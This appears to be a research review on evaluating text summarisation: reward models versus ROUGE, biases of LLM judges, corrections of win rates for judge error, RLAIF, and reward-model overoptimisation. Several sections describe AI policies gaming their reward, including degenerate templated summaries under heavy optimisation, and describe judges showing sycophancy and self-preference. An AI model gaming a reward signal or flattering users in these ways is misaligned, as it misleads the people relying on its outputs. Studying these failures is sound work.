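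Between the 6.7B baseline and the policy trained on feedback, the larger reward model's agreement with labellers fell from about 70% to 62%. The labellers' agreement with each other fell too, from 71% to 60%, so the reward model may have got worse or the labels may have got noisier. A rough calculation can separate the two. Assume again that every pair has a right answer and that labellers slip independently of each other, and now also of the score. If two labellers agree at rate $A$ and the score agrees with one labeller at rate $B$, the score picks the right answer at rate

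$$q = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{B - \frac{1}{2}}{\sqrt{2A-1}}$$

For the reward model, this gives 81% on the baseline's summaries and 77% on the trained policy's, so noisier labels could account for much of its decline. But varying the labellers' 60% by up to one standard error puts the 77% anywhere from 72% to 91%, so the data can't show whether they do.

The formula gives ROUGE 61% agreement with people on the baseline's summaries and 50% on the trained policy's. Noise of this kind moves a useful score's agreement closer to 50% but not all the way, so ROUGE seems to have lost any ability to match people's judgements on the trained policy's summaries.

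The smaller reward model lost 10 points on the policy's summaries, while the larger one, which the policy had trained against, lost 7. If the policy had exploited weaknesses specific to the larger model, that model would probably have lost more, so there is no clear sign of this at this fairly mild level of optimisation. However, both reward models were trained on the same comparisons and could share weaknesses.

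### Why scores lose power as systems improve

The same automatic score will pick the better of two summaries less often when the summaries are closer in quality. The difference between their scores can be modelled as their true difference in quality plus an irrelevant difference, such as a chance overlap of words with the reference. If both differences follow bell curves of equal width, the score picks the better summary 75% of the time. If the differences in quality are half as large and the irrelevant ones stay the same, it picks the better summary 65% of the time. If they are a quarter as large, it does so 58% of the time.

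The same thing happens when researchers compare whole systems, the usual use of ROUGE. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, surveyed recent papers and found that the average reported improvement on CNN/DailyMail was 0.5 points of ROUGE-1, which counts single-word matches. Among systems less than half a point apart, their best estimate was that ROUGE-1 had almost no correlation with the human ranking. Metrics usually look better because the standard test includes many pairs of systems that differ widely and are easy to rank. BERTScore, which compares words by meaning, and QAEval, which checks whether a summary answers questions drawn from the reference, also did much worse on close pairs.

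*Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization* (2020) found that, on two collections, the correlation between metrics and human judgements shrank as the comparison narrowed to the top few systems, and eventually turned negative. But on a third collection, of systems that extract sentences, several metrics agreed better with people when only the top systems were compared.

An earlier study concluded that automatic metrics disagree with each other particularly about high-scoring summaries. *Metrics also Disagree in the Low Scoring Range* (2020) repeated the experiments and found the same disagreement within the low-scoring and average ranges when each was taken separately. Metrics may therefore disagree because the summaries being compared are similar in quality, whether that quality is high or low.

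*References Matter* (2025) also reports weak or no correlation between metrics and human ratings of individual summaries. The correlations are lower for summaries by large language models than for those by older systems, but the two groups come from different datasets, which may explain part of the difference. A metric's correlation with human ratings of older systems' summaries is a poor guide to how well it will judge summaries by current models. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (2024) recommends constantly gathering new human judgements on the best current systems and testing whether metrics can tell those systems apart.

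### Tests with edited summaries

Agreement rates don't show which features of a summary affect its score, so Stiennon and colleagues also built pairs in which they knew the better summary in advance. When they swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the larger reward model scored the original higher 97% of the time and the smaller one 93%. Such a swap leaves most words in place, so it would barely change the ROUGE score. These results are good evidence that the reward models' scores depend on who did what to whom, but weaker evidence that they depend on whether the summary matches the post, because some swapped stories may be implausible whatever the post contains.

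Both models also scored a post's own title above another post's title at least 97% of the time, even when the other title came from the same forum. Sentence order had a smaller effect. The larger model scored a post's first three sentences higher in their original order than in a shuffled order in 76% of cases, and the smaller model in 68%.

Labellers made small edits to improve existing summaries. The larger reward model scored the edited version higher in 83% of cases, and a separate group of people preferred it in 84%. The model did worse when the edit made the summary shorter. In one example, a friend smashes the writer's phone after seeing a picture of a tarantula, and the summary ends with the loss of "a good friend". When a labeller changed "friend" to "phone", the reward fell by 0.64, which corresponds to a predicted 35% chance that a person would prefer the corrected version.

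In another test, the researchers added "What should I do?" to reference summaries of posts from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice. The smaller reward model scored the version with the question higher in 66% of cases, probably because most of its training posts were about relationships, where writers often do want advice and a good summary may end with that question. The larger model made this mistake in only about a quarter of cases.

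The larger model was not always better. It scored a title above a version that repeated it 58% of the time, against 85% for the smaller model. It also scored a reference summary above three random sentences from the post less often (60%, against 70%). In both tests the worse text was usually the longer one, so a single weakness may explain both results. Tests like these check only for faults that people have thought of, so they can miss others.

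### Reward models as metrics

ROUGE and a reward model can appear in the same table because each takes a text and returns a number meant to track human judgement. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that reward models and evaluation metrics are the same kind of object, studied by two communities that rarely read each other's work. He sampled up to 300 papers per field per year from 2021 to 2025 and sorted the works they cited by keywords in titles and abstracts. Fewer than 10% of citations went from one field to the other. Keywords are a crude way to sort papers, but the gap was stable from year to year.

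Gehrmann thinks the separation between research on reward models and research on automatic metrics has led researchers to repeat old mistakes and overlook existing tools. He tested CometKiwi, a three-year-old translation metric with 550 million parameters, on difficult translation pairs from a benchmark for reward models. It picked the better translation 86% of the time for English into Chinese, compared with 80% for GPT-4o, but 59% of the time for Chinese into English, compared with 77% for GPT-4o. In a second experiment, on whether a source supports a summary, a specialised model trained on human ratings had a correlation of 0.59 with human judgements, compared with 0.50 for the best general language model.

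These results show that a specialised metric can outperform a much larger general model on the task the metric was designed for. They are weaker evidence about reward models as defined here, because both experiments compared the metric with language models prompted to judge, not with models trained on comparisons to produce a score.

He criticises the summarisation work more directly, because Stiennon and colleagues compared their reward model with ROUGE and a few simple rules but not with existing meaning-based metrics. The reward model's lead over ROUGE therefore doesn't show that it was better than the best metric of 2020. That metric would probably have done better than ROUGE, though the results of Deutsch and colleagues suggest it would also have struggled to distinguish between summaries of similar quality.

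Gehrmann doesn't want the two fields to merge. If developers train a model against a score and then evaluate it with the same score, they can't tell from the evaluation whether the model has learned to exploit the score's faults.

### Which biases remain in newer reward models

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that three of its reward models agree with people 71% to 81% of the time. These figures come from the developers' own collection of general preference pairs, so they aren't comparable with the 62% and 70% for summaries.

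*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models for biases. Three came from the Skywork series, including one that ranked first on *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 1,865 prompts. Most of the tests used questions with checkable answers, so a preference for the wrong answer was clearly an error.

All five models gave lower scores to answers that expressed uncertainty. Their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when a correct answer began with an admission of uncertainty. When both answers were wrong, they scored the confident one higher, although the hedged one was less misleading. They also favoured answers in certain positions in a list. Length still distorted their scores, and some of the newer models penalised long answers.

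Fein and colleagues could reduce these three biases without retraining. For hedging, they averaged the reward model's internal representations of hedged answers, subtracted the average for direct answers, and scaled the result to length 1. This vector, $p$, is the direction that separates hedged from direct answers. They then removed it from the representation $h$ of each new text:

$$h' = h - (p^\top h)\,p$$

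The reward model computes its score from $h'$ instead of $h$, so the component of $h$ along $p$ no longer affects the score. Removing the directions for all three biases together lowered average benchmark accuracy only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

This treatment could not reduce sycophantic agreement with users who were wrong without also reducing useful agreement with users who were right, or causing other problems. To measure sycophancy, the researchers kept only questions that a reward model got right when the user offered no opinion. When the user then suggested a wrong answer, the models favoured it in 24% to 63% of cases. The scores also varied with how closely a text resembled the writing of particular language models. These correlations were weak on average, at about 0.1, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some models.

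It is unclear how far this applies to summaries. The penalty for expressing doubt is the most worrying, because a faithful summary has to keep the source's qualifiers. If a source reports that a drug may help, a reward model with this bias could favour a summary that drops the "may". However, the hedges in the experiment expressed the writer's own doubt about an answer, so a qualifier taken from the source might have a different effect.

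### What agreement cannot predict

An agreement rate is an average over summaries from an existing policy. Training against the score changes what the policy writes, so a fault too rare to affect the average can become common. Suppose one summary in 1,000 has a defect that gives it the highest score. Only about one pair in 500 contains such a summary, so the defect can lower the agreement rate by at most 0.2 points, which is less than the standard error of every figure in the table above. But if a system draws 512 summaries and keeps the one with the highest score, there is a 40% chance that the one it keeps is defective. Reinforcement learning can make such defects even more common, because each update makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Stiennon and colleagues found that under heavy optimisation an earlier version of their reward model became negatively correlated with human preferences.

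Agreement rates also don't measure the size of the differences between scores. Dividing every score by 100 would leave all the agreement rates unchanged, but in PPO the KL penalty would outweigh the reward and the policy would hardly change. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) therefore measures both a reward model's accuracy and how widely its scores vary across the policy's own outputs. It reports accuracy separately for those outputs and for texts from other sources.

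Malik and colleagues tested directly, on general tasks, whether more accurate reward models give better results. Accuracy on their benchmark correlated strongly with the quality of best-of-N outputs and was somewhat useful for guiding PPO. But PPO results could get much worse when the reward model and the policy came from different model families, so the top-ranked reward model may be the wrong one for a particular policy.

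## Tests of language models as judges of summaries

An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model that is given a source document and prompted to assess one or more summaries of it. Judges are easy to use because they need no training on comparisons of summaries, and researchers can change the criteria they apply by rewording the prompt. However, two studies that use the same model with different prompts may be measuring different things.

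### How to set up a judge

In a single rating, the judge sees one summary and returns a number. Researchers often average over all the numbers the judge might have given instead of taking only the likeliest. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, a Google study, asked for a rating from 1 to 10 and computed

$$s(y\mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i\mid y,x)$$

where $P(i\mid y,x)$ is the probability the judge gives to rating $i$ for summary $y$ of post $x$. If the judge puts 60% on a 7 and 40% on an 8, the score is 7.4. A single rating involves no rival summary, so the order of the summaries can't affect it. The drawback is that some judges give nearly everything the same mark. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models rate sets of story ideas on a seven-point scale. Two of them put at least 81% of their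 ratings on two adjacent scores.

A pairwise judge sees two summaries and picks the better one. Lee, Phatale and colleagues first had the judge explain which summary was better on coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. They then added the explanation to the prompt and used the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2" as a soft label, such as 60% for the first summary and 40% for the second. A ranking judge sees three or more summaries in one prompt and puts them in order. Ranking takes fewer calls, since one call on four summaries covers all six pairs, but the four can be presented in 24 different orders.

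A human-written reference can be included in the prompt as an example of a good summary, or it can be one of the two summaries being compared. A poor reference distorts the result in both cases, as it does with human judges.

### The case for model judges

Lee, Phatale and colleagues estimated that labelling with a model cost less than a tenth as much as human labelling. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared five judges, and the cheapest good configuration cost about $0.001 per verdict. At that price, rejudging all 64,832 of Stiennon and colleagues' comparisons would cost about $65.

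Model judges also apply the same instructions to every pair, while human labellers each weigh accuracy against coverage in their own way. Other researchers can rerun the evaluation as long as the judge stays the same, but it may change, because Soumik notes that some of the model names he used point to whichever version is newest.

The most important argument for using language models as judges is that they agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. Rafailov and colleagues tested this on Reddit TL;DR with GPT-4 and 25 volunteers, mostly Stanford students in technical subjects. Each comparison paired a summary from one system with one from the PPO policy at temperature 0, its best setting. With the simple prompt, GPT-4 had to choose the summary that better covered the most important points. The concise prompt added that a good summary is precise and concise and leaves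 out unimportant details. All figures in the table are percentages except the number of human judgements.

| Compared with PPO at temperature 0 | DPO | Supervised baseline | PPO at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgements | 272 | 122 | 199 |
| Win rate, people | 58 | 43 | 17 |
| Win rate, GPT-4, simple prompt | 47 | 27 | 13 |
| Win rate, GPT-4, concise prompt | 54 | 32 | 12 |
| GPT-4 agrees with a person, simple prompt | 70 | 77 | 86 |
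| GPT-4 agrees with a person, concise prompt | 67 | 79 | 85 |
| Two people agree | 65 | not measured | 87 |

Rafailov and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with a human judge about as often as two human judges agreed with each other, on both close and easy pairs. GPT-4 ranked PPO above DPO with the simple prompt, but ranked DPO first with the concise prompt, as the volunteers did. With the simple prompt, it also favoured longer, more repetitive summaries than people did, so the researchers used the concise prompt for their main results.

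The agreement rates don't reveal this. On the DPO pairs, the simple prompt agreed with people slightly more often than the concise prompt, but its win rate was 11 points off, compared with 4 for the concise prompt. If all the percentages cover the same judgements, they imply that GPT-4 with the simple prompt agreed with people on about 65% of the pairs where they chose DPO and 77% of those where they chose PPO. With the concise prompt, the figures were 68% and 65%. The concise prompt's win rate was closer because its errors were more evenly balanced between the two sides and so largely cancelled out.

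With either prompt, GPT-4's judgments greatly overstated how much PPO had improved the summaries over the supervised baseline. People preferred PPO's summaries to the baseline's 57% of the time, but GPT-4 chose them 68% or 73% of the time, depending on the prompt.

### The order of the summaries

Swapping the order of two summaries in the prompt often changes which one a language model chooses. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) showed three models pairs of news summaries in both orders. GPT-4 reversed its choice in 25% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 58% and the 7B version of Llama 2 in 89%. These figures are averages over two questions: which summary was better, and which one the model had written. On the quality question alone, GPT-4 reversed on 23% of pairs from XSum, a dataset of one-sentence news summaries, and 9% of pairs from CNN/DailyMail.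 Llama 2 reversed on practically every CNN/DailyMail pair, so its choices there contained no information about quality.

The effect on a win rate can be large. Suppose a judge compares policies A and B on 100 posts. A wins in both orders 40 times, B wins in both orders 25 times, and on the other 35 posts the judge picks whichever summary comes first. If A's summary always comes first, A's win rate is 75%. If B's always comes first, it is 40%. Running both orders and counting each reversal as half a win gives A

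$$\frac{40 + 35/2}{100} = 57.5\%$$

Choosing the order at random for each post, as Rafailov and colleagues did, gives the same figure on average with half as many judgements, though it adds random variation of about 3 points in this example. Dropping the 35 reversals gives 62%, which is the win rate among only the pairs that got the same verdict in both orders. A study therefore needs to report how many verdicts reversed and how it counted them. Running both orders removes only the advantage of coming first. People may have had clear preferences on those 35 posts, but the judge's verdicts don't show what they were.

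Newer judges seem less affected by answer order. When Soumik gave five models pairs of identical answers, the rates at which they chose the first and the second differed by at most 4 percentage points. However, the judges could call a tie, which is easy when the texts are identical. On real pairs, Soumik ran both orders and recorded a tie whenever the verdicts disagreed. The share of ties rose by 8 to 17 percentage points, so order still changed a fair number of verdicts, even though the judges had little overall preference for the first answer.

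Recording every reversal as a tie can lower a judge's measured accuracy. Soumik tried this rule on LLMBar, a benchmark of pairs in which one answer is clearly better but the other is superficially attractive. Agreement with the correct answers fell for all five judges, by up to 11 points. Much of the drop comes from the scoring. When a verdict reverses, one of the two orders gives the right answer, so a single call is right about half the time, but a tie always counts as wrong because the benchmark has no ties. Averaging the two orders to compute a win rate avoids this problem.

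### A judge's own summaries

Judges may also favour text they wrote. Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 each summarise 1,000 articles from XSum and 1,000 from CNN/DailyMail. Each model then compared its own summary with one by another model or a person, without being told who wrote either. The self-preference score is the probability the judge gave to its own summary, averaged over both orders of presentation, so 0.5 is neutral. GPT-4 scored 0.71 on XSum and 0.91 on CNN/DailyMail, GPT-3.5 scored 0.58 and 0.43, and Llama 2 scored 0.51 on both.

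The researchers did not control for quality, so GPT-4's summaries may simply have been better. Some of the rival summaries were CNN/DailyMail highlights, which human labellers also rate poorly. However, there is indirect evidence of bias. When two models judged each other's summaries against their own, their scores added up to more than 1, so for some articles both must have preferred their own summary and at least one must have been wrong.

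"LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations" tested whether models prefer their own text because they recognise it. After GPT-3.5 was trained on 500 XSum articles to pick out its own summaries, its recognition score rose from 0.54 to 0.90 and its self-preference score from 0.58 to 0.90. Across many such training runs, models with higher recognition scores also tended to have higher self-preference scores.

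Training may instead have taught the model to favour some surface feature, which it then used to answer any question about two summaries. One control run fits this explanation. Training GPT-3.5 to pick the longer CNN/DailyMail summary lowered both scores on that dataset to below 0.2, perhaps because its own summaries were usually shorter. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not prove that recognition causes the preference.

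Later work has tried to separate self-preference from quality. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) repeated the news experiments using GPT-5's judgements as the standard for which summary was better, after checking the GPT-5 prompt against a small set of human judgements. This is a useful control, but GPT-5 comes from the same developer as GPT-4 and may share its preferences.

Chae and colleagues removed the influence of wording by having ten models each choose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200. The models then rated all the choices, including their own, without knowing which model had made them. Seven of the ten gave their own choices higher average scores. The difference fell to 0.003 points out of 7 once the researchers allowed for the quality of the choices and the strictness of each judge, and excluded the two judges that barely distinguished between sets. This suggests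 that much apparent self-preference comes from real differences in quality. But the models weren't judging prose, so the study can't rule out a preference for familiar phrasing, which is where self-preference would show in summaries.

Labels clearly affected the judgements. In tests by Chae and colleagues, the judge scored a set of choices about 0.4 points higher when told the choices were its own than when told they were another language model's, regardless of who had made them. Panickssery and colleagues found a similar effect on XSum, where GPT-4 gave its own summary an average probability of 0.73 with correct labels and 0.32 with the labels swapped. On CNN/DailyMail the average fell only from 0.94 to 0.89.

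The simplest precautions are to hide who wrote each summary and to use a judge from a model family that wrote none of them. If several models both write and judge summaries, researchers can leave out each judge's verdicts on its own summaries, as Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues did in their 2026 comparison.

### Overlap with human-written summaries

Excluding a judge's own summaries doesn't help if judges prefer machine-written text in general. In *Blind to the Human Touch*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested nine small judges, most of them with 1 to 12 billion parameters, on news articles from CNN/DailyMail and how-to articles from WikiSum. To limit the effect of length, they kept only articles with human summaries of 95 to 105 words and asked the models for about 100 words. They ran every comparison in both orders and counted a win only if the verdicts agreed. They collected more than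 94,000 judgements.

Overlap between each model-written summary and the human one was the average of two versions of ROUGE and two of BLEU, a similar count of shared word sequences. None of the judges often chose the human summary. All but the smallest preferred the model's summary more strongly when the overlap was lower. This held even for summaries by a 1B model. When the two summaries were more alike, the judges more often chose by position, with larger judges tending to pick the last summary and smaller ones the first.

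Part of this pattern is unavoidable. As two summaries become more alike, there is less reason to prefer one, so clear preferences must weaken and order must matter more. Few ordinary summaries had high overlap, so Fang and colleagues created more by asking models to rephrase the human summary while keeping its long phrases. The high and low ends of the overlap scale therefore contain different kinds of text.

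A more serious gap is that no humans judged the same pairs. A model summary with little overlap may have been better than the human one, especially on CNN/DailyMail, in which case the judge was right to choose it. The results show that these judges have a consistent preference, but human verdicts are needed to tell how much of it is bias.

The preference for model summaries may not extend to stronger judges. In the comparison by Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, five much larger models mostly preferred the human references. Before using a judge to compare model summaries with human ones, researchers can check how often it agrees with people on pairs of low, medium and high overlap. If it disagrees with people mainly on low-overlap pairs, the win rate against references is unreliable.

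### Length, formatting and which remedies work

Many studies have found that judges prefer long answers. To test whether all judges do, Soumik took 50 answers averaging 64 words and had a model pad them to about 178 without adding facts. The length bias in the table is the share of pairs in which a judge chose the longer version minus the share in which it chose the shorter. The other columns give percentage agreement with the benchmark's correct answers. MT-Bench contains general questions and people's comparisons of the answers. "Reasoning" means the judge analysed both answers before choosing, and "combined" adds a scoring rubric and a second call with the answers in reverse order.

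| Judge | Length bias | MT-Bench, plain | MT-Bench, combined | LLMBar, plain | LLMBar, reasoning | LLMBar, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 66.0 | 65.5 | 83.5 | 83.5 | 76.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 58.0 | 69.5 | 74.0 | 87.0 | 78.0 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 65.0 | 65.7 | 73.4 | 76.4 | 65.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 65.0 | 69.5 | 66.5 | 70.5 | 53.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 63.5 | 71.0 | 80.0 | 83.0 | 81.0 |

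Length bias differs between model families. The Gemini models and Llama preferred padded answers, but GPT-4o and Claude did not. Soumik describes Claude as preferring concise answers, but its score of −0.12 came from only 50 pairs and could easily be due to chance. The prompt also affected the results, with GPT-4o's score rising from −0.04 to +0.26 when it had to reason first. In a separate test, Soumik cut complete answers to about 40% of their length, and all five judges chose the complete version at least 88% of the time. They could therefore recognise useful content, even though some also rewarded filler.

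Formatting had a larger effect. Four of the five judges chose an answer with headings and bullet points far more often than the same content in plain prose. Two people who judged a sample of these pairs chose the formatted version only 57% of the time. If one summariser writes bullet points and another writes paragraphs, removing the formatting before judging is a simple precaution.

No remedy worked in every test. The combined method significantly improved agreement for three judges on MT-Bench but lowered it for three on LLMBar, partly because of its rule for ties. Having the judge reason first was the safest choice, as it never clearly hurt agreement on either benchmark. None of the methods reduced length bias in all five models. Comparing summaries of equal length, or adjusting statistically for length, addresses length bias more directly.

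The experiments used general questions rather than summaries, and Soumik ran them between April and June 2025 on models that their developers have since replaced. The individual scores matter less than the variation between them. A remedy that works for one judge and task may fail for another, so researchers need to test their own judge on their own kind of summary.

### Correcting a win rate for judge error

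If researchers know how often a judge is wrong, they can correct its win rates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend a 1978 formula in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. Epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues present the formula for answers that are right or wrong, and Fiedler (2026) notes in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that it also applies to win rates.

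Let $\theta$ be the share of pairs on which people prefer A. The judge is right on a share $q_A$ of those pairs and on a share $q_B$ of the pairs where people prefer B. It chooses A when it is right about the first group or wrong about the second, so its observed win rate for A is

$$p = q_A\,\theta + (1-q_B)(1-\theta)$$

Solving for $\theta$, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) does, gives the corrected win rate:

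$$\theta = \frac{p + q_B - 1}{q_A + q_B - 1}$$

Suppose the judge is right on 80% of the pairs where people prefer A and on 70% of those where they prefer B. If its verdicts give A a win rate of 55%, the corrected figure is $(0.55 + 0.70 - 1)/(0.80 + 0.70 - 1) = 0.25/0.50$, or 50%, so A's apparent lead comes entirely from the judge's errors.

The judge's raw win rate for A can only range from 30%, if people never prefer A, to 80%, if they always do. This is too high when the true rate is below 60% and too low when it is above 60%.

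The correction makes the estimate less precise. The denominator, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses, and dividing by a small J magnifies the errors in the other numbers. Suppose researchers estimate the two accuracy rates in the example from 200 pairs labelled by humans, who prefer each policy in half of the pairs. Even with unlimited verdicts from the judge, the 95% margin of error on the corrected win rate is about 12 percentage points, compared with 7 when using only the 200 human labels.

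A method called PPI++ combines the two kinds of label better. It starts from the human win rate on the labelled pairs and adjusts it if the judge's labels favour one side more on those pairs than on the others. In this example, it would reduce the margin to about 6 points. The gain is small because the judge is mediocre, and a more accurate one would reduce the margin further.

### When the errors differ between policies

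Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that a judge's error rates can be measured once and reused, even on a different mix of test cases, provided its errors depend only on which answer people prefer. This reduces the need for human labels, which are expensive. But a judge that favours long or familiar-sounding text will make different errors on different policies.

Suppose the rates of 80% and 70% come from comparing policy A with the references. Policy B writes in a style the judge is biased towards, so on B's pairs the judge is right 90% of the time when people prefer B and 60% when they prefer the reference. People prefer each policy to the references 50% of the time, but the judge's results give win rates of 55% for A and 65% for B. Correcting both with A's rates gives 50% for A and 70% for B, which increases B's false lead from 10 points to 20.

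Fiedler proves that any mismatch in error rates produces a bias proportional to 1/J. He suggests reporting J for each system, with its uncertainty, and distrusting a shared correction if the values differ. But a shared correction can be biased even when the values are equal. In the example, J is 0.5 for both policies, so the check would pass. Comparing each of the two accuracy rates between the policies would reveal the problem.

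He also shows the failure on exam questions. On biology questions, one judge's J was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. A shared correction then ranked the worse model above the better one with high confidence.

The results of Rafailov and colleagues show that the danger applies equally to summaries. With the concise prompt, GPT-4 agreed with people on 68% of the pairs where they preferred DPO and 65% of those where they preferred PPO. For the pairs with the supervised baseline, the same algebra gives 63% where people preferred the baseline and 91% where they preferred PPO. Correcting the baseline's reported win rate of 32% with the DPO rates would give about −7%, which is impossible, whereas the volunteers' figure was 43%. The samples are small, but the difference between 65% and 91% is too large to be due to chance.

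The remedy is to collect human labels for every policy in the comparison. A policy also changes during training, so rates measured at the start may not hold at the end.

### Training on the judge's labels

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model replaces people in labelling the comparisons used for training, and the rest of the process stays the same. Lee, Phatale and colleagues used Google's PaLM 2 to relabel the comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected from people. They trained one reward model on these labels and another on the original human labels, then used each to train a small summariser.

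When people ranked the results, they preferred the summariser trained on AI labels to the supervised baseline 71% of the time, and the one trained on human labels to the baseline 73% of the time. In a direct comparison of the two, each won half the time. Both wrote longer summaries than the baseline but still beat it after a statistical adjustment for length. When the labelling model was only the same size as the summariser, people still preferred the trained summariser to the baseline 68% of the time. Combining human and AI labels did no better than using human labels alone.

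The researchers also tried using the judge's 1-to-10 rating directly as the reward, without a reward model. People preferred the resulting summaries to the baseline's 74% of the time, and to those from the version with a reward model trained on the same small labeller's choices 60% of the time. A reward model learns from summaries written by the untrained policy, so it can become outdated as the policy changes. Direct ratings avoid this problem, but every quirk of the judge affects the reward.

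These results are convincing because people did the final evaluation. If a language model similar to the labelling judge had done it, a high win rate would have shown only that training had moved the policy towards summaries that such models rate highly. Suppose the labelling judge picks the more assertive of two equally good summaries 80% of the time, while people have no preference. A policy trained on its labels might learn to sound more assertive than the baseline on every post without writing better summaries. A judge with the same bias would then give the policy a win rate of 80%, although people would give it 50%.

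Checking the labels in advance may not reveal this problem, because the judge's labels can agree well with people's if few of the original summaries differ in assertiveness. Lee, Phatale and colleagues also measured agreement only on pairs where the human labeller had been confident, which leaves out the close calls where such a bias would matter most. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that bias and overconfidence in the judge can distort what the policy learns.

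The best check is to have people who took no part in the labelling judge the final summaries, as Lee, Phatale and colleagues did. Even if the budget covers only a few hundred human comparisons, it helps to have the labelling judge compare the same pairs. A much larger gain with the judge than with people suggests that the policy has learned to produce features that the judge rates more highly than people do. Scoring with a model from another family is cheaper but gives less protection, since Fang and colleagues tested judges from six developers and found that most favoured machine-written summaries.

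## What happens when a summariser is optimised harder

A reward model's scores become less reliable as training changes the policy's summaries. To measure this, researchers train several policies against one reward model, let some move further from the starting policy than others, and ask people to judge the summaries. As the policies move further, the quality people see first rises and then falls while the reward model's scores keep rising, and training past the peak in quality is called overoptimisation.

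### Human verdicts on a series of policies

Stiennon and colleagues ran this experiment with an earlier 1.3B reward model, trained on about three quarters as many comparisons as their final one. They trained a range of policies with PPO, varying β, the weight of the KL penalty. The KL divergence was 3.8 at a β of 0.10, 9.4 at 0.07 and 19 at 0.05. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with the reference summaries.

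A difference in reward converts into a probability of winning, so the researchers could plot a predicted win rate next to the actual one. Under light optimisation, labellers liked the summaries better than before. As optimisation went on, the actual win rate fell further below the prediction, and eventually the two were negatively correlated, so that a higher predicted win rate went with a lower actual one. The negative correlation holds only for heavily optimised policies. On pairs of summaries from the supervised baselines, the final reward model of the same size still matched labellers' preferences about two thirds of the time.

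The researchers published samples from a policy with a KL divergence of 250 from the baseline. A summary has at most 48 tokens, so on a geometric average this policy made each token it generated at least 180 times as likely as the baseline did. For the final 6.7B policy, the factor was about 1.4.

Nearly all the samples follow one template. A post about a broken fridge becomes a complaint about a landlord who "stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" The summary then lists what the delay is harming, adds a demand for change with some swearing, and ends with "pls halp". Stiennon and colleagues describe such summaries as long, poor and full of idiosyncrasies, but still true to the rough gist of the post. That description fits the fridge summary better than some of the others. One summary says that a man who would like to learn gymnastics is stubbornly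 putting it off, and another says that a girlfriend who hides her own online activity is snooping.

Each part of the template resembles something a good summary of a relationship post might contain: who is at fault, what the writer has tried, what is at stake and a request for advice. Most of the training posts were about relationships, so the policy may have learned to include all four parts whatever the post was about.

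This is the best evidence on the question because people judged the summaries. But it covers one small reward model and very short summaries, so the KL divergence at which quality peaked can't be used to predict where it would peak in another system.

### ROUGE against reward models

ROUGE can be overoptimised too. Stiennon and colleagues optimised it using best-of-N, with up to 2,048 summaries per post from the 1.3B baseline. Best-of-N allows a fair comparison between ROUGE and reward models, despite their different scales, because it depends only on how a score ranks the summaries. Quality peaked at a smaller N with ROUGE than with any of three reward models, and the peak was substantially lower.

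ROUGE did worse than the reward models even though it is computed from the reference summary, which the reward models aren't given. The reference itself would get a perfect ROUGE score, so a summary that improves on it can't score higher.

The formula for the KL divergence of best-of-N comes from a short calculation. Rank every summary the baseline might write for a post by its score, and let $u$ be the share that score lower than a given summary. For that summary to win, one draw has to produce it and the other $N-1$ draws have to score lower. Best-of-N therefore makes it $N u^{N-1}$ times as likely as the baseline does. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the winning summaries:

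$$\text{KL} = \log N + (N-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u] = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

The last step follows because $\log u$ averages $-1/N$ for the best of $N$ draws, and the calculation assumes no ties. For $N = 64$, $\log N$ is 4.16 and $(N-1)/N$ is 0.98, so the KL divergence is about 3.2. Doubling $N$ adds only about 0.7. A system would need to draw more than three million summaries per post to reach the final 6.7B policy's KL divergence of 14.

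### Why the highest score is often an error

A score can be thought of as true quality plus an error. A summary with an unusually high score probably has both above-average quality and an error in its favour, and the harder a system selects, the larger both become. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, an OpenAI study, give the exact split for the simplest case. If quality $X$ and error $Z$ are independent, follow bell curves and average 0, the expected quality of a summary with score $s$ is

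$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X+Z=s] = s\,\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X)+\text{Var}(Z)}$$

Suppose a summary's score is its quality plus an error, and each has a standard deviation of 1. The best of 64 summaries then scores about 3.3 on average, half from quality and half from error. In this model, selecting from more summaries always raises average quality, so something else must explain why quality falls.

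Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that optimisation produces texts unlike any in the reward model's training data, on which its errors can be much larger. A rare defect has a similar effect, as in the earlier example, where the defect affects one summary in 1,000 and always gets the highest score. The table assumes that defective summaries have a true quality 3 standard deviations below average and that all other summaries follow the simple model above.

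| N | KL divergence | Chance that the chosen summary is defective | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.2 | 1% | 1.0 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 6% | 1.4 |
| 512 | 5.2 | 40% | 0.1 |
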